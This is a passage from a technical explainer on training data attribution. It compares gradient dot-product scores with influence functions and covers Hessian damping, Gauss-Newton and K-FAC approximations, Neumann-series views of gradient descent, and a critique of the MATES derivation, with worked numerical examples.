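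Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, measured how much the choice of formula matters. They ran explicit one-step Adam updates on individual examples and compared the resulting change in held-out loss with two estimates. The estimate that used Adam's update had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with the measured change, and the plain gradient dot product had 0.84. At learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$, the correlation for the Adam estimate stayed above 0.96, while the correlation for the dot product was lower and less stable. Adding a constant to every score does not affect Pearson correlation, so the 0.84 figure would not reveal whether momentum had shifted the zero point.

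The paper's abstract gives a much lower correlation, 0.11, as evidence that plain dot products fail under Adam. That figure is the correlation between scores in a model trained with Adam and scores in a separate model trained with plain gradient descent. The two models have different parameters, so their scores would differ even if both formulas were perfect. The relevant number for someone choosing a formula for an Adam-trained model is 0.84.

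The Adam version need not take much more compute. Ding and colleagues treat the denominator as fixed and drop the smaller terms, leaving a momentum term plus a dot product with each coordinate scaled separately. A version of the ghost dot-product can compute this approximation, and with it GPT-2 trained at 95% of its normal speed. The approximate scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the full formula, but only 0.75 in the first ten updates, when each new gradient changes Adam's averages most.

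## Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

An influence function tracks how the minimum of the training loss moves as one example gains weight, rather than simulating an update. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel's 1974 paper *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* treated influence as a derivative, the rate at which an estimate changes as a little probability moves to one data point. Statisticians then used related calculations to find observations that had a large effect on a regression. Their data sets were tiny by later standards, such as one from 1980, cited by Koh and Liang, with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to deep learning in 2017, largely by showing how to compute it without forming the Hessian.

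### Deriving the formula

Start from parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the training loss, and give example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum is

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big\{ L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \epsilon\, \ell(z, \theta) \big\}.$$

Each training example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes it and $\epsilon = 1/n$ adds a second copy. At any minimum the gradient is zero:

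$$\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

As $\epsilon$ changes, the minimum moves but this equation still holds, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $\epsilon$ must also be zero:

$$\Big[\nabla^2 L_{\text{train}}(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla^2 \ell(z, \hat\theta(\epsilon))\Big] \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

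Setting $\epsilon = 0$ leaves only the Hessian $H$ in the brackets, and solving for the parameter shift gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} g_z.$$

By the chain rule, the held-out loss changes at the rate $-g_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1} g_z$. Reversing the sign, so that helpful examples score positive, gives the influence score and its estimate for removing example $i$:

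$$I(z) = g_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1} g_z, \qquad L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{-i}) - L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, I(z_i).$$

The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the rest of the training data limits one example's effect on the parameters. Where the training loss curves sharply, a small shift makes the model noticeably worse on other examples, so one example hardly moves the minimum, but it can move the minimum a long way where the loss is flat. In the two-parameter example, with curvatures 100 and 1, suppose training has reached its minimum. Example A then has an influence score of $1/100 = 0.01$. Example B has a score of 0.5, fifty times as large, although its gradient dot product is half of A's.

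### A Newton step from the trained model

Newton's method minimizes a function $F$ by fitting a quadratic at the current point and jumping to the quadratic's minimum, which means moving by $-(\nabla^2 F)^{-1} \nabla F$. Apply it to the training loss without example $i$, starting from $\hat\theta$. The gradient of the full training loss is zero there, so only the missing example contributes, and the step is

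$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(H - \frac{1}{n} H_i\Big)^{-1} g_i,$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on example $i$. The influence function predicts a shift of $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_i$. It is the same Newton step, except that the Hessian still includes the curvature of the example that has gone. The matrix in the brackets, without that curvature, is the leave-one-out Hessian (up to a constant factor).

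Fitting a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, shows the difference between the influence function and the Newton step. The minimum is at the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers it to 2.5, a shift of $-1.5$. The influence function divides the removed example's gradient, $4 - 10 = -6$, by five and predicts a shift of $-1.2$. The Newton step divides by four, because only the four remaining examples contribute curvature, and gives exactly $-1.5$, as it is exact whenever the loss is quadratic.

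For linear and logistic regression the correction takes almost no extra work. Each example's Hessian has the form $H_i = w_i x_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is its input and $w_i$ is a number. A standard identity for updating a matrix inverse, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives

$$\Big(H - \frac{1}{n} H_i\Big)^{-1} g_i = \frac{1}{1 - h_i}\, H^{-1} g_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{w_i}{n}\, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i.$$

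$h_i$ is the leverage of example $i$, which lies between 0 and 1. In the mean example it is $1/5$, and dividing $-1.2$ by $4/5$ gives $-1.5$. In ordinary linear regression the leverages add up to the number of parameters $p$, so the average over $n$ examples is $p/n$. With 10,000 examples and 100 parameters, a typical correction is about 1%. With 5,000 parameters the average leverage is 0.5, and the influence function predicts only half the parameter shift for an example with that leverage.

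*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes using the corrected scores in place of the usual ones. A full Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every set of examples removed, whereas influence functions use the same one for all sets. Rescaling each example separately still requires only one inverse, and a group's score is still the sum of its examples' scores. The correction matters less under strong regularization (a penalty on large parameters), because the penalty adds curvature that remains after an example is removed.

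*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) derives how the errors scale for logistic regression on random Gaussian inputs, with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, where $n$ is much larger than $p^2$. When one example is removed, the average error in the parameters scales as $p/n^2$ for the Newton step and $p^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function, ignoring logarithmic factors. The ratio of the influence function's error to the Newton step's error therefore grows as $\sqrt{p}$.

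In linear regression, the Newton step finds the exact new parameters after a training point is removed, but the predicted change in loss can still be wrong because it treats the loss as a straight line between the old parameters and the new ones. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) compares formulas for how much the removed point's own squared error rises. For a point with leverage 0.5 and a current error of 1, the influence function predicts a rise of 1 and the Newton step a rise of 2, but the true rise is 3.

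### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation requires a unique minimum, training that reaches it, positive curvature there, and a change in the training example's weight small enough for a first-order estimate. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters usually comes close to meeting these conditions, but neural networks generally don't.

If the loss has a unique minimum, retraining from scratch reaches the same parameters as adjusting the existing model. Networks with more parameters than examples can have many minima with equally low loss, and the starting values help determine which one training finds. An influence function follows the minimum near the trained model, whereas retraining from a random start may reach a different one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) call this the warm-start gap in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*

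The derivation sets the gradient to zero, which assumes that training has converged, but training usually stops earlier. Koh and Liang trained a small image network for 500,000 steps. Another 500,000 steps, each using the full training set, lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of such extra training as a nuisance when measuring influence. Because influence functions leave this effect out, they consider them arguably more useful than retraining in this respect.

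If the curvature is positive in every direction, $H$ is invertible and the solution is a minimum. But a network's Hessian usually has many eigenvalues (curvatures along its principal directions) near zero and some below zero. Where an eigenvalue is 0.001, $H^{-1}$ multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1,000, so a small error there can dominate the score. An eigenvalue of $-0.001$ also reverses the sign, so examples that help along that direction are scored as harmful.

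A *small change of weight* requires both a large data set, so that removing one example changes the weights by only $1/n$, and an example that contributes little of the total curvature in every direction. The second requirement often fails when parameters are as numerous as examples. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, explains that with few parameters and very many examples, an example's influence approaches a value that depends on that example alone. When the two numbers are comparable, it also depends on every other training example. Removing a group of examples is a larger change than removing one. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the first-order estimate rose sharply as they removed more data, and fell as networks became wider.

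The formula also needs second derivatives, which some losses lack. Koh and Liang tested a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss consists of two straight segments that meet at a corner. The second derivative is zero on both segments, so it doesn't show how close an example is to the corner. The influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples. When they replaced the corner with a smooth curve for the influence calculation only, the correlation between its estimates and the results of retraining rose to 0.95.

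Some of these conditions can be weaker than the classical theory suggests. Rubinstein and Hopkins show in their paper on accuracy that the leave-one-out loss doesn't have to curve upward everywhere. If it curves upward near the Newton step and the Hessian changes slowly along the step, the step ends close to a local minimum of that loss. The theorem still requires the starting model to be at its minimum, and retraining a neural network is not guaranteed to find the same local minimum.

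### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The usual remedy for zero and negative eigenvalues is damping, which replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ for some $\lambda > 0$. If $H$ has eigenvalues $\sigma_j$ and unit eigenvectors $u_j$, the damped influence score is

$$g_{\text{val}}^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z = \sum_j \frac{(u_j^\top g_{\text{val}})(u_j^\top g_z)}{\sigma_j + \lambda}.$$

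Adding $\lambda$ barely changes the contribution of directions with curvature far above $\lambda$. Directions with curvature far below it count as if their curvature were $\lambda$, so no single flat direction can dominate the sum. $\lambda$ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue to make every denominator positive. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for the network above.

Damping also changes what the score estimates, because it is equivalent to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2$ for moving away from the trained parameters. Wei and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that it stops the solution from diverging along a direction of negative curvature and keeps the parameters in the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate. But the choice of $\lambda$ can change the ranking. In the two-parameter example, damping of 1 lowers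 A's score from 0.01 to about 0.0099 and B's from 0.5 to 0.25. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 98, A ranks above B, as it does by the gradient dot product.

Most methods for large models also replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Suppose that a network has a single output $f_\theta(x)$, and the loss is a function $\phi$ of that output. The Hessian of one example's loss has two parts:

$$\nabla^2 \ell = \phi''(f)\, \nabla f\, \nabla f^\top + \phi'(f)\, \nabla^2 f.$$

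The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ keeps the first part, averaged over the training set, and drops the second. Squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers and language models) curve upward as functions of the output, so $\phi''$ is never negative and neither are the eigenvalues of $G$. Many eigenvalues can still be zero, since with 1,000 training examples and one output, $G$ has at most 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues, however many parameters the network has. $G$ therefore still needs damping.

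*Better Hessians Matter* describes two cases in which the dropped part, $\phi' \nabla^2 f$, is small. If the model fits every example almost perfectly, $\phi'$ is close to zero. If the network is very wide, its output can stay nearly linear in the parameters throughout training, so $\nabla^2 f$ is close to zero. Otherwise, dropping this part can lose information about both positive and negative curvature.

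Bae and colleagues showed that the damped Gauss-Newton version of the influence function is a first-order estimate of what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This is the model obtained by adjusting the trained model to raise its loss on the removed example, with one penalty for changing its predictions on the training set and another for moving its parameters. For squared error and cross-entropy, the penalty on predictions amounts to training on the model's own outputs instead of the real labels. The trained model therefore minimizes that penalty by construction, whether or not training had converged.

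### Models that are not at a minimum

Wei and colleagues instead keep the ordinary training loss and derive a formula for a model whose gradient is not zero. Their target is further training from the final parameters $\theta^f$. They first estimate how continued training on all the data would move the parameters, using a damped Newton step:

$$\hat\Delta = -(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta^f).$$

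They then apply the same differentiation as before to the quadratic approximation of the loss around $\theta^f$, without assuming that $\theta^f$ is a minimum. Leaving out example $i$ shifts the result of continued training by approximately

$$\hat\Delta_{-i} - \hat\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\big(g_i + H_i \hat\Delta\big),$$

with $H$, $g_i$ and $H_i$ all computed at $\theta^f$. Taking the inner product with $g_{\text{val}}$ gives the estimated rise in held-out loss. At a minimum $\hat\Delta$ is zero, and the formula reduces to the damped influence function.

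Adding the extra term $H_i \hat\Delta$ to the example's gradient $g_i$ gives, to first order, the gradient the example would have after the continued training. Suppose the example has gradient 1 and curvature 2 in a one-parameter model, and continued training would move the parameter by $-0.5$. The updated gradient is $1 + 2(-0.5) = 0$, so the example has no estimated influence on the continued model, although the standard formula would give it some. Most implementations omit the term on the grounds that it is small near a minimum, and Wei and colleagues also omit it from their main experiments. Computing the term with the Gauss-Newton matrix requires no second derivatives of the network.

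### Making the inverse affordable

Forming and inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, and for a million parameters $p^3$ is $10^{18}$. But the score only requires the vector $s = H^{-1} g_{\text{val}}$, which can be reused for every training example $z$ to compute its influence, $s^\top g_z$. Multiplying $H$ by a vector doesn't require forming $H$, and for one example it takes as long as computing a gradient, up to a constant factor. Koh and Liang used two iterative methods built on such products.

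*Conjugate gradients* turns the inversion into a minimization. The function $\frac{1}{2} t^\top H t - g_{\text{val}}^\top t$ has its minimum at $t = H^{-1} g_{\text{val}}$ if $H$ has only positive eigenvalues. The algorithm chooses search directions so that later steps don't undo earlier ones, and in exact arithmetic it finishes within $p$ steps. Far fewer steps usually give a good approximation, but each step requires a pass through the whole training set.

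*LiSSA* replaces the full training set with small random samples. It starts from $s_0 = g_{\text{val}}$ and repeats

$$s_j = g_{\text{val}} + (I - H)\, s_{j-1},$$

estimating $H$ from a new random example or minibatch each time. In one dimension, with a curvature of 0.5 and a held-out gradient of 1, the sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching the correct value of 2. With a curvature of 3 it is 1, −1, 3, −5, and it diverges, so users scale the loss down to keep every eigenvalue at or below 1. Flat directions then converge slowly. With a curvature of 0.001, a thousand steps recover only about 63% of the right value. Bae and colleagues note that stopping early therefore acts like additional damping. Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *HyperINF*, use a different iteration, Schulz's method, which roughly squares the error at each step once it is close. It multiplies whole matrices, so they first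 replace the Hessian with a much smaller approximation.

*K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids iteration by simplifying the Gauss-Newton matrix. It treats each layer separately, ignoring curvature that involves two layers at once. As in the ghost dot-product, one example's gradient for a layer is an outer product of the layer's input $a$ and error signal $\delta$. The layer's curvature is therefore an average of products, which K-FAC replaces with a product of averages:

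$$\mathbb{E}\big[a a^\top \otimes \delta \delta^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[a a^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta \delta^\top\big].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Inverting such a product only requires inverting its two factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have two million between them. The approximation is exact if inputs and error signals are independent. If they tend to be large on the same examples, it underestimates the curvature. For instance, if $a^2$ and $\delta^2$ are both 4 on one example and both 0 on another, the average of their product is 8, but the product of their averages is 4.

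*EK-FAC* keeps K-FAC's directions and corrects its curvature value along each one. It rotates each gradient into those directions and measures the mean square of each component, which gives the correct 8 in this example. *Better Hessians Matter* traces most of K-FAC's error to the curvature values that this step corrects. EK-FAC cannot correct the directions, so it misses curvature that couples one direction to another. Researchers have used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with about 50 billion parameters.

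*TrackStar*, which Google researchers designed to trace language models' outputs to their pretraining data, compresses the gradients before inverting any matrix. It divides each gradient coordinate by the optimizer's estimate of its typical size, then applies random projections. It uses the average outer product of the compressed gradients, which is small enough to invert, in place of the Gauss-Newton matrix. TrackStar also scales the resulting vectors to equal length, so the final score is a cosine similarity.

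*DataInf* uses a closed formula. It approximates the Hessian of each layer by the average outer product of the training gradients, plus damping, and then swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i \Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \|g_i\|^2}\Big).$$

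The last expression comes from the Sherman–Morrison formula and requires only inner products of gradients. The swap is not exact. For example, in one dimension, with squared gradients of 0 and 2 and damping of 1, the correct inverse is 0.5 and DataInf's is 0.67. Each matrix in the final sum differs from the identity in only one direction, so when the training gradients point in many directions, the average of these matrices stays close to a multiple of the identity. This is probably why Wei and colleagues found that DataInf's scores are nearly proportional to gradient dot products.

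## How one gradient step stands in for the inverse Hessian

The gradient dot product and the influence score both have the form $g_{\text{val}}^\top M g_z$ and differ only in the matrix $M$, which is $\eta I$ (the learning rate times the identity matrix) for the gradient dot product and the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ for the influence score. Replacing $H^{-1}$ with $\eta I$ assumes that the training loss has a curvature of $1/\eta$ in every direction.

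In the two-parameter example, the learning rate is 0.01, so the assumed curvature is 100. This matches the first parameter's curvature, so A's gradient dot product and influence score are both 0.01. The second parameter has a curvature of only 1, so B's gradient dot product is 0.005, a hundredth of its influence score of 0.5. As a result, B ranks below A by gradient dot product but above A by influence score. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the gradient dot product is $\eta\sigma$ times the influence score.

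If the assumed curvature is wrong by the same factor in every direction, every score is multiplied by the same constant and the ranking doesn't change. The more serious error is ignoring how curvature differs between directions, because those differences reflect how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each one. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023), a paper on predicting how a training run would go with different data, points out that influence functions split the credit among redundant examples. A hundred examples that teach the same essential fact can all rank below a single one that teaches something less important. Extra copies of an example usually raise the curvature along its gradient, which lowers the influence score of each copy. The gradient dot product depends only on the current parameters, the example and the held-out data, so extra copies lower it only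 if they have already led the model to fit the example better.

### Strong damping and Newton steps

When the damping $\lambda$ is far above the largest curvature, the damped inverse $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $\frac{1}{\lambda} I$, so the damped influence score is close to the gradient dot product multiplied by a learning rate of $1/\lambda$. In the two-parameter example, A's score is 1.82 times B's at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 1.98 times at $\lambda = 10{,}000$, close to the ratio of 2 that the gradient dot product gives.

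Wei and colleagues arrive at the same relation from further training. If the second-order term is dropped from their damped quadratic approximation of the training loss, the minimum is at a parameter change of $\Delta = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta^f)$. Leaving out example $i$ shifts that minimum by $\frac{1}{n\lambda} g_i$, so the estimated rise in held-out loss is

$$\frac{1}{n\lambda}\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g_i.$$

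This is the gradient dot product again, with the factor $1/n$ that appears in every estimate for removing one example. The derivation suggests that the gradient dot product should work well when the model will move only a short way from its current parameters and curvature has little effect. Wei and colleagues note that $\lambda$ could be used to interpolate between the two kinds of score. In their experiments, influence scores matched the results of further training better with damping of 0.01 than with 0.001.

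Guu and colleagues relate the scores by changing the step instead of the penalty. They imagine one more training step on example $z$ from the final checkpoint, and estimate the drop in loss to first order. If the step is $-\eta g_z$, the estimate is the gradient dot product. If it is $-H^{-1} g_z$, as in Newton's method, the estimate is exactly the influence score. (Strictly, Newton's method would take the gradient and the Hessian from the same function, whereas this step combines one example's gradient with the Hessian of the whole training loss.)

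The equality holds only for the first-order estimate. A full step of $-H^{-1} g_z$ on B moves the second parameter by 0.5, far enough for the curvature of the held-out loss to matter, and the measured drop in loss is 0.375 instead of the estimated 0.5. For A, the drop is 0.005 instead of 0.01. Adding one copy of an example to a training set of $n$ examples moves the minimum by only about $1/n$ of this step, so the error from curvature is much smaller.

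Adam falls between gradient descent and Newton's method. In the earlier example, B's estimated score was 5 times A's under an Adam step and 50 times A's under a Newton step. The values of $\sqrt{v}$ in that example, 10 and 1, are the square roots of the two curvatures. When squared gradients are proportional to curvature, Adam divides by the square root of the curvature rather than by the curvature itself, as the influence function does.

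### The inverse Hessian as a sum of gradient steps

The Newton step relates the two scores by changing the optimizer. Ordinary gradient descent also leads to the influence function if it runs for long enough. Suppose that training has reached its minimum $\hat\theta$ and continues with gradient steps on the full training set, but example $z$ now has an extra weight $\epsilon$ at every step. Near the minimum, the gradient of the training loss is approximately $H(\theta - \hat\theta)$. The displacement $d_k = \theta_k - \hat\theta$ therefore follows

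$$d_{k+1} = (I - \eta H)\, d_k - \eta\,\epsilon\, g_z.$$

Each step adds a new push from the example, $-\eta\,\epsilon\, g_z$, while the rest of the training data pulls the existing displacement back towards the old minimum. Starting from $d_0 = 0$, the displacement after $K$ steps is

$$d_K = -\epsilon \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \eta\,(I - \eta H)^k g_z.$$

The term with index $k$ is the push from $k$ steps ago, as the $k$ later steps have left it. The term with $k = 0$ is the latest push, and it produces the gradient dot product. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the whole sum is an ordinary geometric series:

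$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \eta\,(1 - \eta\sigma)^k = \frac{\eta}{1 - (1 - \eta\sigma)} = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{provided that } 0 < \sigma < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

If every curvature lies in that range, the matrices behave the same way. The result is a Neumann series:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \eta\,(I - \eta H)^k = H^{-1}.$$

The displacement thus converges to $-\epsilon H^{-1} g_z$, the shift the influence function predicts. The influence function sums the effects of every past use of an example, each altered by the training that followed. The one-step score includes only the effect of the latest use, before later training changes it.

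The table shows the estimated drop in held-out loss per unit of extra weight on A or B, when that weight is kept for a given number of steps. The learning rate is still 0.01 and the held-out gradient is still $(1, 1)$.

| Steps with the extra weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01485 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0478 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.317 |
| No limit | 0.01 | 0.5 |

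In A's direction, $1 - \eta\sigma$ is zero, so each step erases the displacement from earlier steps and A stays at its first value. In B's direction, each later step removes only 1% of the displacement, so the pushes accumulate. B overtakes A at the third step and ends at fifty times A's value.

After $K$ steps, the sum along a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is $\big(1 - (1 - \eta\sigma)^K\big)/\sigma$. This is close to $1/\sigma$ when $K\eta\sigma$ is large and close to $K\eta$ when it is small. Stopping after $K$ steps therefore acts much like damping of about $1/(K\eta)$, because directions with curvature below that value get roughly equal weight. Whether the gradient dot product or the influence score is more accurate depends on the number of steps. After three steps, the accumulated effect of B is 0.01485. Three times its gradient dot product is 0.015, about 1% too high, while its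 influence score is 0.5.

The iterative method LiSSA computes this series with a learning rate of 1, so stopping it before its first iteration gives the gradient dot product.

Much of the theory comes from research on tuning hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the strength of a penalty or the weight given to a training example. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) proves that differentiating through k gradient steps, starting from a minimum, gives k terms of the Neumann series. It also notes that several earlier methods, including the reweighting algorithm of Ren and colleagues, replaced the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which is equivalent to differentiating through a single step.

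In *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) bounded the error from keeping only the last $K$ steps of a longer run. If $\alpha$ is the smallest curvature and the learning rate $\eta$ is at most one over the largest curvature, the bound shrinks in proportion to $(1 - \eta\alpha)^K$. In the two-parameter example this factor is $0.99^K$, which takes 459 steps to fall below 1%. For conjugate gradients the factor is about $0.9^K$, which takes 44 steps. But Shaban and colleagues point out that conjugate gradients have this advantage only at the minimum. Away from it, solving the inverse-Hessian equation accurately does not control the error, whereas the truncated sum still describes steps that training took.

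### When the series does not apply

The series converges only if the curvature is positive in every direction. If the curvature is zero in some direction, the terms there never shrink and the sum grows without limit, and if it is negative, each term is larger than the one before. The learning rate must also be small enough, below 0.02 in the two-parameter example.

Even if these conditions hold, an example rarely appears in every update. In a single-epoch run it appears once, so its effect is one term of the series, $\eta\,(I - \eta H)^k g_z$, where $k$ is the number of updates that follow. In the example with A and B, after one later step A's effect is gone and B's is 0.00495. The gradient dot product still ranks A first. The influence function correctly ranks B first, but its score for B is about a hundred times too large because it sums the series as if B had been used in every update.

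The Hessian also changes during real training. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, give an example the weight $1 + \epsilon$ at each of its uses and differentiate the final parameters with respect to $\epsilon$. For plain SGD this leads to

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{t+1} H_{t+1})\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t),$$

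where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss at step $j$. This calculation, called unrolled differentiation, needs neither a minimum nor positive curvature. It does need the parameters from every step, which for a large model take up far too much memory. If the loss is the same at every step and training converges, the result approximately coincides with the influence function.

Bae and colleagues describe a case in which the two calculations give different answers. A model trains first on one data set and then on another, and by the end it has partly forgotten the first. The influence function for the combined data assumes that the final parameters are the best ones for both sets together, so it cannot account for the order in which the model saw them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues present the two calculations as answers for different training algorithms, one that finds the minimum of the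 loss and one that runs a fixed sequence of SGD steps. On this view, it would be a mistake to treat the influence function as the correct answer for a short run or the one-step score as the correct answer for a long one.

### When the two rankings agree

Let $u_j$ be the principal directions of the Hessian and $\sigma_j$ their curvatures. Each direction contributes $c_j = (u_j^\top g_{\text{val}})(u_j^\top g_z)$ to the inner product of the gradients, and the two scores are

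$$\eta \sum_j c_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \frac{c_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

The rankings must agree if all the curvatures are equal. They must also agree if all the candidates' gradients lie in directions that share one curvature, or if the held-out gradient does, because only those directions contribute to the scores. If the candidates' gradients can point anywhere, agreement is guaranteed only when the held-out gradient lies in such directions, since the scores then give the same order only when $H^{-1} g_{\text{val}}$ points the same way as $g_{\text{val}}$.

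In all other cases, some pairs of examples can swap ranks, as A and B do, and an example's score can even change sign. A third example, C, has gradient $(1, -0.2)$, so it helps along the steep direction and does harm along the flat one. Its gradient dot product is 0.008 and its measured one-step score is 0.003, so C counts as helpful by both measures. Its influence score, however, is $0.01 - 0.2 = -0.19$. If C keeps its extra weight at every step, it lowers the held-out loss for the first five steps and raises it from the sixth onward.

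A positive dot product between the training and held-out gradients guarantees a positive influence score only if the two gradients are very similar. If the largest curvature is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the inverse Hessian can turn the held-out gradient by an angle whose sine is as large as $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$. The cosine similarity between the two gradients must exceed this value for the guarantee to hold. For $\kappa = 100$ the threshold is 0.98. In neural networks, where many curvatures are close to zero, it is practically 1.

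Typical agreement can be better than the worst case. At a minimum, the training gradients average to zero. Suppose also that the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ over the training set is proportional to the Hessian, which is roughly true for some models. The Pearson correlation between the two scores across the training set is then

$$r = \frac{\|g_{\text{val}}\|^2}{\sqrt{\big(g_{\text{val}}^\top H\, g_{\text{val}}\big)\big(g_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{val}}\big)}}.$$

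This correlation is always positive, so examples with high one-step scores tend to have high influence scores too. But it can be weak. With the curvatures and held-out gradient from the two-parameter example, it is $2/\sqrt{101 \times 1.01}$, or about 0.20. It approaches 1 as the held-out gradient concentrates in directions of similar curvature.

### The derivation in MATES

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, a method for choosing the pretraining data of language models, present the one-step score as an estimate of the influence function. Their derivation has five premises. In the notation used here, with positive scores for helpful examples, it runs as follows:

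1. *The model $\hat\theta$ minimizes the training loss, and its Hessian is positive definite.* The influence score of an example $x$ is then $I(x) = g_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1} g_x$.
2. *An extra weight of $1/n$ is small enough for a first-order estimate.* Let $\hat\theta_{+x}$ be the model after adding $x$ and optimizing again. It differs from $\hat\theta$ by about $-\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_x$, so $I(x) \approx -n\, g_{\text{val}}^\top (\hat\theta_{+x} - \hat\theta)$.
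3. *The held-out loss is nearly linear over this shift.* The inner product then becomes a difference between two losses, $I(x) \approx n\,\big(L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta) - L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta_{+x})\big)$. The factor $n$ is the same for every example, so it can go.
4. *The calculation stays meaningful for a partly trained model $\theta$, provided that damping makes $H + \lambda I$ positive definite.* The current model $\theta$ takes the place of $\hat\theta$.
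5. *One optimizer step on $x$ from the current model can replace the re-optimized model.* What remains is the held-out loss before the step minus the held-out loss after it, which is the one-step score.

After the third step, the inverse Hessian no longer appears in the formula, but only the notation has changed. The formula again expresses the difference in loss between two fully optimized models, which influence functions were meant to estimate, and the effect of curvature is now contained in $\hat\theta_{+x}$. The fifth premise removes that effect. Yu and colleagues support this premise only by remarking that the gradient step brings $x$ into the optimization of the current model.

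For the premise to preserve the ranking, the shift from one step must be proportional to the shift from optimizing again, with the same constant for every candidate. With gradient descent, this means that $\eta g_x$ must be proportional to $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_x$. Equal curvature in every direction would ensure this, as would an optimizer that multiplies gradients by the inverse Hessian. Very strong damping would also suffice, but the fourth premise requires only enough damping to cancel any negative curvature. The fifth requires damping far above the largest positive curvature, which the derivation never assumes. Yu and colleagues give Adam as an example of the optimizer, and its rescaling of gradients may supply part of the missing correction.

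The fourth premise also assumes more than it appears to. Re-optimizing a partly trained model would include all its remaining training, which would move the parameters much further than any single example could. Using the current held-out loss as a baseline doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every candidate. But the examples that most help the current model may differ from those that would most help the finished one.

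*MATES* also assumes that the effects of the examples in a batch add up. To check this, Yu and colleagues trained for one step on batches of 16 and used regression to estimate each example's share of the resulting changes in loss. The shares agreed well with the scores from steps on single examples, as long as both came from the same state of the model. This agreement supports adding scores within one update, but the experiment did not test whether one update can replace optimizing the model again.

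Yu and colleagues also justify the one-step score more directly in the same paper. They aim to find the batch that gives the lowest held-out loss after the next update. For a batch of one example, the one-step score measures exactly that, without any assumption about the Hessian. This leaves open whether choosing the best data for the next update also produces the best model at the end of training.

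### The case for leaving the Hessian out

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, defend replacing the influence function with the gradient dot product in deep networks. They argue that the exact influence function is often unavailable because users have to add damping to the Hessian. The Hessian may not be invertible if they add too little, and adding a great deal gives the gradient dot product anyway.

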